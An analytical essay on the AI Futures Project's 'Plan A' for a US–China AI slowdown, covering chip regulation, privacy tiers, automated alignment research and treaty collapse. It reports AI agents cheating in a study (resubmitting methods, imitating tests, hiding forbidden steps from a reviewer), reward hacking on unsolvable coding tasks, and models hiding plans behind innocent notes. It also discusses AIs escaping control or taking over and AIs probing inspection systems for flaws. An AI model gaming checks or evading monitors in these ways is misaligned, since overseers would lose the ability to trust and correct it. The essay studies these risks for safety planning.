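Companies that sell AI today would stay in business (Alexander's examples in Astral Codex Ten are Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek). They would train and run their models in declared data centres, and could sell anything up to the capability ceiling to customers anywhere in the world. Countries that joined later would follow the same rules in exchange for access to the models, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth AI creates. Even below the ceiling, models on public sale should be bad at AI research, and after 2030 companies could no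 longer train new advanced open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

Customers could choose among many suppliers. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) gives the project's forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. They would all stop at the same ceiling and could read one another's methods, so they would have to compete on things like price and reliability. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI would then resemble packaged food, with many similar products, each labelled with what went into it.

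### A pump maker and a private user

Suppose a 40-person water pump company in Ohio rents AI agents in 2032 to design pumps, write software and answer customers. The agents run in the supplier's data centre, and the supplier probably keeps records of their work. Alexander says nobody would hunt down old models, so the company can also keep running, on its own chips, an open-weight model it downloaded before the ban. It needs a permit for each robot.

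Some useful products would be unavailable, such as an AI that keeps learning on the job and could pick up a company's habits as a new employee does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic of the AI Futures Project, quotes a passage of the scenario in which a Chinese company gets promising results with such a system in 2031 and the two governments ban the technique. Safety cases depend on studying a model before anyone uses it, so they would no longer hold if the model gained new abilities afterwards. The pump maker's agents would have to rely on written notes instead. If the company wanted a model trained on its own repair records, it would presumably have to be trained in a research data centre, where outsiders could read the method.

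Under Plan A, a private user in 2032 would need no licence for a phone or laptop. The plan regulates AI chips, which cost far more than ordinary devices (Alexander puts an H100 at $40,000). He reports an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. A user could ask a fairly weak AI about a medical problem without leaving a record, or ask a stronger one whose operator keeps the conversation.

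By 2036 the limit on AI capability has stopped rising, and the pump maker and the private user can both use AI that matches the top human experts in every field. New products are cheaper or faster, but no more capable. The pump maker has the equivalent of a team of leading engineers, and so do its competitors. If it wants a new factory run by AI and robots, it has to build it in a special economic zone that foreign inspectors can visit. The private user's new laptop may be taxed, or contain a chip redesigned so that it can't train AI. The project suggests such measures if production of consumer devices heads towards twice today's level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

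In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and the share of Americans with jobs falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% by 2036–37, a loss of about seven jobs in eight. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year. The citizen's dividend replaces wages. In Alexander's version, it starts later and lower than in Hamamoto's, at $25,000 a person in 2033, and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. One reason to doubt this growth is that several things have to go right together. A commenter on the project's launch post pointed out that investors must keep paying until AI earns enough, power stations and chip factories must be built quickly, and robots must become good enough to build them. The project replied that these bottlenecks are real but not tight enough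 to prevent such growth. If robots came late, AI could still take office jobs before the economy had grown enough to pay for the dividend.

### The gap between internal and public models

AI companies can use their newest models internally before they sell them. The AI Futures Project's list of near-term policies includes a limit on how far internal models may be ahead of public ones. Even the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* favors this idea, because people understand AI better when they can use roughly what the companies use. The limit would also spread the benefits of AI more widely.

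The gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI it releases matters much more when research is fast. If a company holds back a model for three months at today's pace, its staff are three months ahead of the public. At the speed research reaches by late 2030 in the scenario's racing version, the same delay would put them ahead by about 60 years of progress at today's pace. A few executives could then have advice on business, politics or hacking that nobody outside the company could match. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would be far better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the opposite.

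Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), similarly complained in June that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier AI research while restricting others from doing so. Howard opposes slowing AI down, but he argued that anyone who wants to should prefer the opposite rule, which would bar only the leading company from using its best model for such research. He said the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That seems wrong, because the company in second place could use the leader's model to overtake it, and a third could then overtake the second. His rule would do more to narrow the gap between companies than to slow them down.

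Plan A does nearly the opposite of what Howard suggests, since it lets the public use strong AI for almost everything except AI research. Without that exception, a covert project could pose as an ordinary customer and rent AI equivalent to thousands of expert researchers. But the exception also gives insiders more access than the public to AI for AI research, where they gain most from such an advantage. The plan's research data centres could reduce this problem, because outsiders could rent chips there and work in public view.

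The exception may also be hard to put into practice. Much of AI research is programming and statistics, which the pump maker needs too. Developers could leave material about AI out of a model's training data, or train the model to refuse to help with AI research. A commenter on the launch post doubted a similar idea in the scenario, that developers could teach an AI to defend computers without also teaching it to attack them. Another noted that people reliably get around refusals. A company that runs its own model can at least watch for this and cut off the customer, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.

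### The ban on new open-weight models

The same difficulty applies to other dangerous uses. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the model. Alexander points out that the American government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, over fears of hacking and terrorism, then lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards. A developer couldn't enforce such safeguards on an open-weight model.

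Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but doubts that it would take away much. The newest open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and he asks whether companies would still give models away if training cost $10 billion in 2030. Most open-weight models now come from a few Chinese companies, and the Chinese government could stop the releases at any time.

Plan A bans open weights but tries to preserve one of their benefits, a way around government censorship, by requiring AI research to be published. If a government pressed its own companies to censor their AI, people could use an equally good model that a company in another country had built from that research. Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban without the publication requirement, or order foreign companies to block its citizens. He says foreign companies always comply when the United States demands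 this. Some users could get around the block, but most of them would be technically skilled people who would otherwise have run an open-weight model.

The critic thinks this overlooks how people use open weights. A medium-sized company can run a model on servers it controls, and individuals can buy access from small firms that specialize in privacy. Even people who do neither may benefit, as they do from strong encryption. When many ordinary people encrypt their messages, someone who comes under threat can start doing so without looking suspicious. This is a good argument for keeping some private option, though that option doesn't require the most capable models to be open.

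Allowing new open-weight models would also carry a large risk. One commenter expected that without the ban, terrorists would use them to engineer pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Those defences don't exist yet, so relying on them would be risky. A compromise would be to permit new open-weight models up to a level that testers had found safe, and to raise that level as defences improved.

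### Who would keep the conversations?

Zero data retention means an AI company does not store customers' prompts or the model's responses. According to the critic, Plan A has three tiers, each with a worldwide cap on compute. The shares below assume companies use all the compute the three caps allow, and the last column assumes a world population of nine billion.

| What the operator promises | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Compute per person |
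|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed non-retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One chip for 90,000 people |
| Probabilistic non-retention | 100 million | 0.1% | One chip for 90 people |
| No promise | 100 billion | 99.9% | 11 chips each |

The critic gives no dates for these caps. If the world has 60 billion chips in 2034, as Hamamoto reports, it would reach 100 billion around 2035. If the same caps applied in 2032, when the world would have about 14 billion chips, the two private tiers together would make up about 0.7% of them.

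Individuals could use AI privately more than these shares suggest, because ordinary conversation needs little compute. Suppose one H100 running a small model can write 2,000 words a second across all its users. The guaranteed tier would then provide each person on Earth with about 1,900 words a day, enough for a few short conversations, and the middle tier would provide nearly two million. But stronger models need more compute per word, and the critic reports that the plan permits only a few comparatively weak AIs to run with full non-retention. The pump maker's agents, which work all day on confidential designs, would almost certainly run in the tier with no promise.

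Much therefore depends on what "probabilistic" means, which the critic doesn't explain. The operator might keep a random sample. If it kept one conversation in a thousand, someone who had ten a day would have three or four on file after a year, on average. A secret mentioned in only one conversation would probably not be kept, but there would be a 97% chance that the operator had kept at least one of that person's conversations. Alternatively, an automatic filter might keep whatever looks dangerous. A commenter guessed that the plan would work this way, and suggested that the system warn users before it keeps anything and delete the record if a check finds it harmless.

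The caps probably exist because privacy makes inspection harder. Inspectors can't rerun a job if the company has deleted the messages. A hundred thousand unchecked chips would matter little, since that is a fifth the size of the covert project in the scenario's example. A hundred million would be 200 times the project's size, so inspectors would want to check at least a sample.

If this is the reason, the private tiers could be larger. Inspectors need the records only until they have picked their samples, so companies could delete the unsampled ones after a week. The network limits at inference sites don't depend on stored messages.

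### Would inspection make mass surveillance easy?

The critic mainly fears that governments would misuse the inspection equipment. By the mid-2030s, people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read the traffic in the monitored data centres could read almost everything that mattered. The critic compares this power to having access to every file on your computer.

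Cankaya's taps would send out only hashes, not the readable text the critic assumes, so a foreign inspector would learn very little about anyone's conversations. The greater worry is a government's power over its own citizens. It controls the territory where the data centres stand, so it could order companies to hand over their records or replace the taps with devices that copy everything. One commenter noted that American officials can already compel a company to disclose conversations, but only with good reason to suspect wrongdoing. Direct access through hardware would let them bypass the company, which can now ask for that reason.

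Alexander replies that governments already regulate many industries this closely. American makers of addictive medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that sell them, register with the government and accept inspections. The system annoys doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and nobody calls it a dictatorship. He estimates that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of industries for regulatory burden. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and certify the physical security of their customers' customers, and that he doesn't remember hearing about it at the time.

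He also expects the rules to raise chip prices by only a few percent. The price of computing power falls by about 30% a year, which would offset a 5% increase in less than two months. However, his estimate seems to cover only registration and inspection. The cap on chip production could raise prices much more.

The comparison with medicines works well for the rules on chips, which Alexander set out to defend, but less well for conversations. An AI company's records may consist mostly of its users' thoughts, which an inspector would not learn by counting a patient's pills. Alexander answers that this surveillance already exists. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen of its staff had earlier debated whether to report the killer's violent ChatGPT messages to the police. He argues that only something like Plan A would end such monitoring, because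 it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. If the critic's figures are right, that guarantee would cover about a millionth of the permitted compute.

In his reply to the critic, Kokotajlo argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D than under Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how it was trained or regulated. He thought only Plan S could plausibly be less frightening than Plan A in this respect. He also said Plan A "would still work OK" without the open-weights ban and with far more private use. That weakens the case for caps as low as the reported ones.

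Companies are already developing technology for more private AI use. Apple, quoted by Willison, describes extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for answering AI requests without keeping users' data, to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. A company can therefore build privacy into the kind of hardware that Plan A would regulate, although Apple's system doesn't also have to satisfy foreign inspectors.

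Keeping governments to the promise of zero data retention is harder. The critic notes that the plan has elaborate threats to stop either country from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to enforce this promise. Another commenter asked why China would sign Plan A when it could sign the same agreement without the privacy rules. Dropping those rules would give both governments more power over their citizens without putting either at a disadvantage to the other. Kokotajlo accepted that the governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the same was true of every other proposed plan.

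A defender of the plan hoped that competition would protect privacy. Companies that can't sell a smarter AI than their rivals might offer more privacy, and European governments that wanted to use AI for state secrets would need a way to prove that they weren't spying on one another. The critic doubted that foreigners could use a system built for European officials, and trusted small companies more than the EU, China or the United States. Competition would probably protect the pump maker better than it would protect a Chinese dissident, whose government can block foreign services. The dissident's only remaining private AI might be an old open-weight model on a home computer.

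## Could the permitted AI systems solve alignment in ten years?

Besides serving customers, the permitted AI systems would do most of the alignment research. During the pause in the late 2030s, developers could run billions of AIs at the level of top human experts, each thinking perhaps a hundred times as fast as a person. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that these AIs could do tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. A billion AIs at that speed could do that much in less than a year.

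Counting researcher-years overstates the benefit, because many steps in research must be done in order. Five years at a hundred times human speed would give each AI 500 years of thinking. One of the scenario's authors guesses that a good enough science of alignment might take hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed, so 500 years may or may not be enough. Experiments would also slow the AIs down, since thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. A bigger difficulty is that, for much of the decade, nobody would know whether to trust the AIs' work.

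### How developers would come to trust the AIs

Developers would need trustworthy AIs to find out how to make AIs trustworthy. Plan A is meant to avoid this problem by proceeding in stages, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours.

At first, developers assume the AIs may have the wrong goals, and keep them confined and monitored while they work. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible for human-level tasks, because a human expert can look at what an AI did and say what it should have done.

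Developers then use the AIs' work to find the AIs' own flaws. Kokotajlo expects ordinary vices, such as occasional dishonesty picked up in training. Researchers would change the training, see how the model's behavior changed, and try again. They would also use interpretability, the study of what the calculations inside a model represent, to check whether the model was pursuing some other goal. Eventually they could write textbooks explaining how a model learned the concept of honesty and which part of its training made it act on that concept. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years and a huge investment would produce AIs that really are honest and cooperative, at least in the situations people have tested.

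Such an AI might still behave badly in a new situation, or make a mistake when designing its successor. But it would be trying to help, so developers could give it harder problems. It might invent kinds of AI that people can understand from the ground up, or prove mathematically how a system will behave. Each trusted generation would then help design the next.

Small errors could add up along this chain. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its good behavior, that behavior would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations and about a 60% chance of surviving fifty. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Greenblatt's answer, which is to hand over the research only to AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Errors would then shrink from one generation to the next, but the plan would depend on correctly judging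 whether the first AIs given the research met that standard.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to raise capabilities too quickly, then keep humans formally in charge of the research long after those humans can no longer follow it. They would prefer developers to measure when AIs have become better than people at managing the work, and then deliberately hand it over.

### Why safety effort matters more than time

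One of the scenario's authors argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than a ten-year slowdown with weak AI systems. On this view, the parties should care less about the slowdown's length than about how much useful safety work gets done and how much speed and performance developers can give up for safety.

The usefulness of safety work depends partly on which systems researchers can study. If the world had stopped AI development for ten years before the transformer was invented, most of what safety researchers learned in that time might not have applied to transformers.

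The paper's main example of a safety tax is the cost of keeping models' reasoning readable. Over a long task, today's models carry forward almost nothing except the steps they write out. Kokotajlo compares them to a person who keeps forgetting everything and has to rely on old notes. Such a person would struggle to pursue a secret plan, because it would have to be in the notes. A model could instead pass its internal calculations directly from one step to the next, a method known as "neuralese".

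Suppose neuralese were five times as efficient as readable methods and the parties banned it. If companies' compute grew fourfold a year, they would reach any given level of capability about 14 months later than with neuralese. If neuralese were ten times as efficient, the delay would be about 20 months. If the agreement froze the number of chips instead, companies would have to wait for better readable methods to catch up.

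Such taxes would multiply, so two fivefold taxes would make a 25-fold one, which would take about two years and four months to absorb. A developer would also gain little from accepting such a tax if the model learned to write innocent notes while doing something else, so Kokotajlo would redesign training to make models rely more on what they write.

Other safety taxes are mostly time and labor. For example, some of the coding exercises companies use to train their models are impossible to solve honestly, so a model can earn a reward on them only by cheating. Companies try to find and remove these exercises, but a company in a race has more urgent work.

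A slowdown that starts too early or is badly run could leave the world worse off. Governments might use up political support for a pause, and the more careful developers might lose their lead. Meanwhile, the number of chips could keep growing, making a later race faster. The author who makes this argument still thinks a crude slowdown would probably be better than none, but doesn't think it would be reliably good.

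The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. These went better on average than the group's many exercises that began with a race. In one of them, governments limited compute for AI development without checking how developers used it. As they kept tightening the limit, few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't do alignment research. After a couple of years of little progress, a new American administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games that ended this way. Because players make up the events, the games are useful for finding ways a plan could fail but are weak evidence of how often it would.

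### The authors' estimates

The author who makes the case for safety effort also estimated the chance of a great future under three policies.

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Plan A for ten years, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of strict, uniform limits on compute, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

On these figures, running a slowdown well adds 45 percentage points to the chance of a great future, while having a crude slowdown rather than none adds 30. But the 95% estimate applies to a plan that follows the scenario's path, in which researchers solve alignment, so it assumes much of what a sceptic would want to see demonstrated.

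Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments carry out Plan A, and says other people would give different numbers. This is consistent with the 95%, because he doesn't assume that everything goes well. It is harder to reconcile with a colleague's estimate that the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not escape human control in a race, so if every failed deal led back to a race, the chance of catastrophe would be above 25%. Perhaps he expects many damaged agreements to still offer some protection.

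These numbers are personal judgements, and nobody has made the measurements needed to calculate them. Kokotajlo is also more pessimistic overall than his 15% suggests. He thinks researchers would probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A really well, but he expects that in reality researchers won't solve it in time.

### What automated researchers can do now

Two studies published in the summer of 2026 tested how well AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, do research. One gave them problems with a clear measure of success, and the other gave them open-ended questions.

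Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small models. These included agreeing with users' mistakes, lying under pressure and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the new model on three to five tests, using the formula

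(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that improved from 60% to 80% on a test would get 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method had to improve the model's score on every test. The program also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

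The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed fixes for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. Starting the agents from a human's idea didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the humans received $150.

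The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so its success was partly luck. The agents also depended on people having already written several good tests for each fault. When the agents worked towards only one test, their methods didn't carry over to the others. Nobody has a reliable test for an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave.

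In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The questions had no score for the agents to improve. For each one, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers.

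The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents chose sensible directions, close to those of the human researchers, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

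Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach, but the faults were basic enough that these biases probably don't explain the rejections. The results may be somewhat out of date, since companies have released stronger models, and Plan A's systems would be better still.

The two studies are consistent if current agents are good at improving a score but poor at deciding what is worth measuring. That would be a problem for Plan A, because much of the work of making AI more capable can be scored, so AI could speed it up long before it could do the harder parts of alignment research. According to the roadmap, if AIs are unusually bad at conceptual research that is hard to check, then by the time they can take over safety work, they may also be able to speed up AI research enormously. They could also be far better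 than human experts at skills such as hacking, and much harder to confine.

The AI reviewers give more reason for hope, because they noticed flaws that the agents couldn't fix. This suggests that AIs may become useful for checking research before they can do it well. Plan A needs good checking more than anything else during the years when developers don't yet trust the AIs.

### Convincing but wrong research

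The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also presented weak negative results as real findings, a mistake that could be disastrous in alignment research. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a thousand, and an AI doing safety research examines 200 conversations. There is an 82% chance that it sees nothing wrong. If it then reports that the model is safe, it may mean no harm and still produce a clear, well-written report that is false.

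A misaligned AI might also produce such a report on purpose. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their agents' research runs and detected cheating in 2.4%, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The cheating was clumsy and the rules were clear, and the count leaves out anything the monitors missed. The reviewer that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same problems they did. Plan A would reduce that risk by having AIs from different companies monitor one another.

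Cheating is harder to define, let alone detect, when experts disagree about what makes a good answer. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing tests partly for this reason. They cite other researchers' argument that automated research can be dangerous where human judgement is unreliable, because errors go unnoticed. Their examples of hard-to-supervise problems include getting a model to reveal what it knows, and supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge. Researchers would need to make progress on such problems before they could safely build superintelligence.

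People couldn't check all of the AIs' work. If 100,000 human researchers split the work of a billion AIs running at a hundred times human speed, each would have to review a million researcher-years of work every year. The roadmap therefore predicts that human understanding would limit progress at this stage. Smarter AIs wouldn't help much, because they would have to wait for people to catch up. Developers could use the tens of billions of researcher-years only after they trust the AIs, and building that trust takes calendar time. The need for that time is a stronger reason for a long pause than the number of AIs.

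According to Kokotajlo, researchers at MIRI expect the plan to fail before that point. They think the people in charge will approve AIs that only seem aligned, so the honest workforce he is counting on will never exist. Kokotajlo also thinks the plan's most likely failure is that regulators wrongly approve dangerous systems, with the greatest risk in the first years, when they have the least experience. He and MIRI mainly disagree about how often this would happen. Publishing the research could help outsiders catch the mistake, but they could miss it too.

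Some questions can't be settled by experiment, such as which values an AI should have when people disagree. In the discussion of *ai 2040 plan a*, someone on the project's side conceded that making AIs competent enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The main reply was that many people would have years to work with AIs at about human level. That would help people notice bad arguments, but it doesn't explain how they would recognize a good answer they couldn't have found themselves.

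### Would it take decades?

Some critics think ten years is far too short. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The commenter would rather delay superintelligence for decades and use some of that time to enhance human intelligence. Kokotajlo agrees that ten years probably wouldn't be enough for humans working alone, so they mostly disagree about whether AIs can do trustworthy alignment research.

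One of the scenario's authors replies that raising the ceiling would be useful even if alignment turned out to be impossible. Stronger systems would give researchers better evidence of misalignment, which could persuade governments to agree to a more lasting halt. This would work only if researchers recognized that they were failing and governments listened, even while AI was making their countries very rich.

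Developers could test the AI researchers early by asking them to find faults deliberately hidden in models. Alexander says Plan A would already create some misaligned models, under strict control, to study how they behave. If the AI researchers missed many of the planted faults, or found them but didn't report them, the parties would have a clear reason to postpone the handover. A good result would be weaker evidence, since faults people know how to plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

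## What happens if the agreement collapses?

One of the scenario's authors estimates that an agreement like Plan A has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in its first ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the figure as roughly 48%. Another of the scenario's authors puts the risk from covert projects at only 20%.

Suppose the agreement faces the same risk of failure each year it lasts. The yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so it is about 6.7%, or 6% if the estimate covers the eleven years to 2040. The chance of failure would reach 75% after 20 years and nearly 88% after 30.

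If the agreement could instead collapse only at the start of new American presidential terms, in 2033 and 2037, the risk would be about 29% each time. The risk might also fall as officials got used to working together, or rise as AI became more valuable.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the agreement could collapse in several ways. One country might start an intelligence explosion and ignore everyone's threats. The parties might stop letting each other see into their data centres. Or they might fall out over something unrelated, such as a war over Taiwan.

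### Do arms-control agreements last?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the examples of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much longer. It bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent and lets members inspect one another's stations.

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
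|---|---|---|
| START, then New START | 1994–2009, then 2011–2026 | Russia suspended New START in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine, and it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | From January 2016 | A new American president withdrew in May 2018 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Since 1961 | Still in force |

If the two START treaties count as one, they lasted about 28 years before the suspension, and the Iran agreement lasted a little over two. Two failures in about 30 combined years is a rate of 6.6% a year, almost exactly the author's estimate. Adding the Antarctic Treaty's 65 years lowers the rate to about 2% a year, or 19% over ten years. Three cases are too few to settle the rate, and the estimate depends on which ones seem most like Plan A. The Antarctic Treaty is probably the least similar, because no country had much to gain from putting weapons there.

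Better monitoring would not have saved either agreement. Neither failure began with inspectors catching a country secretly building forbidden weapons, and inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits when the United States left. Friedman likewise argues that monitoring under Plan A can show whether a country has broken a rule, but can't give the country a reason to stay as its leaders, technology and relative power change.

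*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* uses the end of START to argue against stopping AI completely. If the treaty is going to fail anyway, it is better for the race to superintelligence to resume early and under good conditions than later and in chaos. But conditions could also get worse during a slowdown. When START lapsed in 2009, the US and Russia went 14 months without a replacement. This mattered little because neither could gain a decisive advantage in that time. Under Plan A, 14 months could be far more time than a country needed to gain one.

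### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is the stock of chips and methods that builds up during the slowdown and racers could use immediately if the slowdown ended. Forethought, a research group otherwise sympathetic to the plan, gives the most detailed warning about it in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Growth by a factor of *C* would therefore make it about *C*^0.7 times as fast. Forethought applies this to the scenario's growth figures. The last column assumes the explosion would have taken a year in 2030.

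| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

These figures assume that compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, slightly faster than the fourfold cap on production would suggest. With fourfold growth, an explosion in 2033 would take about 20 days. After 2033, compute growth slows to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year for most of the decade.

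The figure for 2040 is the least reliable, because it assumes a rule of thumb holds across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Some steps, such as long training runs and experiments that depend on earlier results, may speed up much less. Kokotajlo gives a milder example, in which a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be about a month away in 2033. But even if each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, a one-year explosion would still shrink to about three weeks by 2040.

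Banned algorithms would add to the overhang. The published research would include methods that governments had judged too dangerous to use, and a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once. If they were ten times as efficient as the permitted methods, the country's effective compute would immediately rise tenfold, as much as in about a year and a half of growth early in the scenario. The efficiency that countries had given up for safety would therefore give them an incentive to leave.

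The agreement would also increase the number of projects able to start an intelligence explosion. If each of the ten or so companies expected near the frontier by 2035 had a 1% chance per year of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be almost 10% per year.

Forethought expects the pause to become unstable, because a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A government that suspects a rival of planning this has a reason to do so first. If the agreement does break down, Forethought expects the race that follows to be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement prevented. One of the scenario's authors agrees that a collapse could easily leave the world at greater risk than if nobody had slowed down.

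How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would happen without it. One author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with a well-run plan and 20% with no slowdown. On those estimates, a 50% chance of collapse would still leave a 47.5% chance overall, more than double the chance without a slowdown, even if every collapse ended in disaster. But for someone who thinks an unrestricted race has a 90% chance of going well, Plan A would break even only if 85% of collapses went well too. The plan is hardest to defend if a shortage of chips would have prevented a rapid explosion anyway, because the agreement would then create the danger it was designed to avoid.

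### Mutually assured compute destruction

The proposal aims to ensure that the new chips don't survive the agreement's collapse. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each country can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing.

1. Each country puts an agreed number of chips into storage, where its rival can't threaten them. These reserves reflect the balance of compute before the deal. In the scenario, the United States holds 80% of them, China 8% and other countries 12%.
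2. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips are then close to its rival and hard for their owner to defend.
3. The chips need a regular coded message from the rival country. If the messages stop, the chips stop working.
4. If the agreement breaks down, each country stops sending the codes and prepares to seize the other's data centres. The people running them destroy the chips before they leave, so the rival doesn't capture them.
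5. Both countries take their reserves out of storage and return to roughly the balance of compute they started with.

The foreign sites are meant to reduce the risk of war. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia, next to Washington, the conflict could easily escalate into a world war. If the data centres were in Mongolia, the owners would destroy their own machines and few people would need to die. One author also worries about sites far from both countries, because the owner might successfully defend them or the rival might decide they were not worth attacking.

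Kokotajlo recommends using both the codes and the foreign sites, because an engineer might find a way around the codes, while troops at the gate are harder to fool. Some people told the authors that the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia, and others said that politicians would never trust a technical shutdown device. Kokotajlo isn't committed to these two host countries, and thinks several others would volunteer in return for money, part-ownership or influence over AI. The choice of host matters because a host could also destroy the data centres on its territory.

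The idea resembles an earlier theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which holds that powerful countries would threaten to sabotage any AI project that endangered their survival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends this theory. The threat would exist without a treaty, but Plan A would make it easier to carry out by placing the targets within reach.

Even if everything worked, only the balance of chips would return to what it was before. People would still know what they had learned from ten years of published research. Even if regulators had slowed algorithmic progress to one doubling in efficiency every two years, algorithms would be about 32 times as efficient by the end of the decade, and so would the chips in reserve. One author suggests keeping the reserves small and adding things that would make a renewed race safer, such as models built with costly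 safety methods and chips that can run only those models.

### Could anyone stop a breach in time?

Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a violation quickly enough. If detection took three days in 2033, the violator would make as much progress in that time as in 75 days of racing in 2030. On the same figures, a violator in 2040 would complete an intelligence explosion in less than a day.

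A careful violator would interfere with the monitoring, begin its violation in secret, and keep copying its newest model weights and discoveries to a safe place. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres and attack its rival's. Even if the rival destroyed everything else a few days later, the violator would have a large head start in rebuilding. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the inspection system. Forethought proposes making AIs everywhere refuse to look for such flaws, but acknowledges that people also need AIs to find them so the flaws can be repaired.

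Kokotajlo replies that total research transparency gives the fastest possible warning. If auditors came once a month, a company would have a month to misbehave between visits. If logs appeared online as the work happened, rival companies and foreign governments would all be watching. This works well against an open breach but less well against sabotage of the monitoring, because cutting off the logs would raise an alarm but successfully faking them would not. Someone would also still have to decide what an alarm meant. An investigation that waits for a second mismatch within a month might work in 2031 but would be useless by the late 2030s.

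Destroying the chips quickly is difficult too. The violator might have disabled the shutdown devices, or might fly in troops to hold the sites. Forethought therefore proposes keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres.

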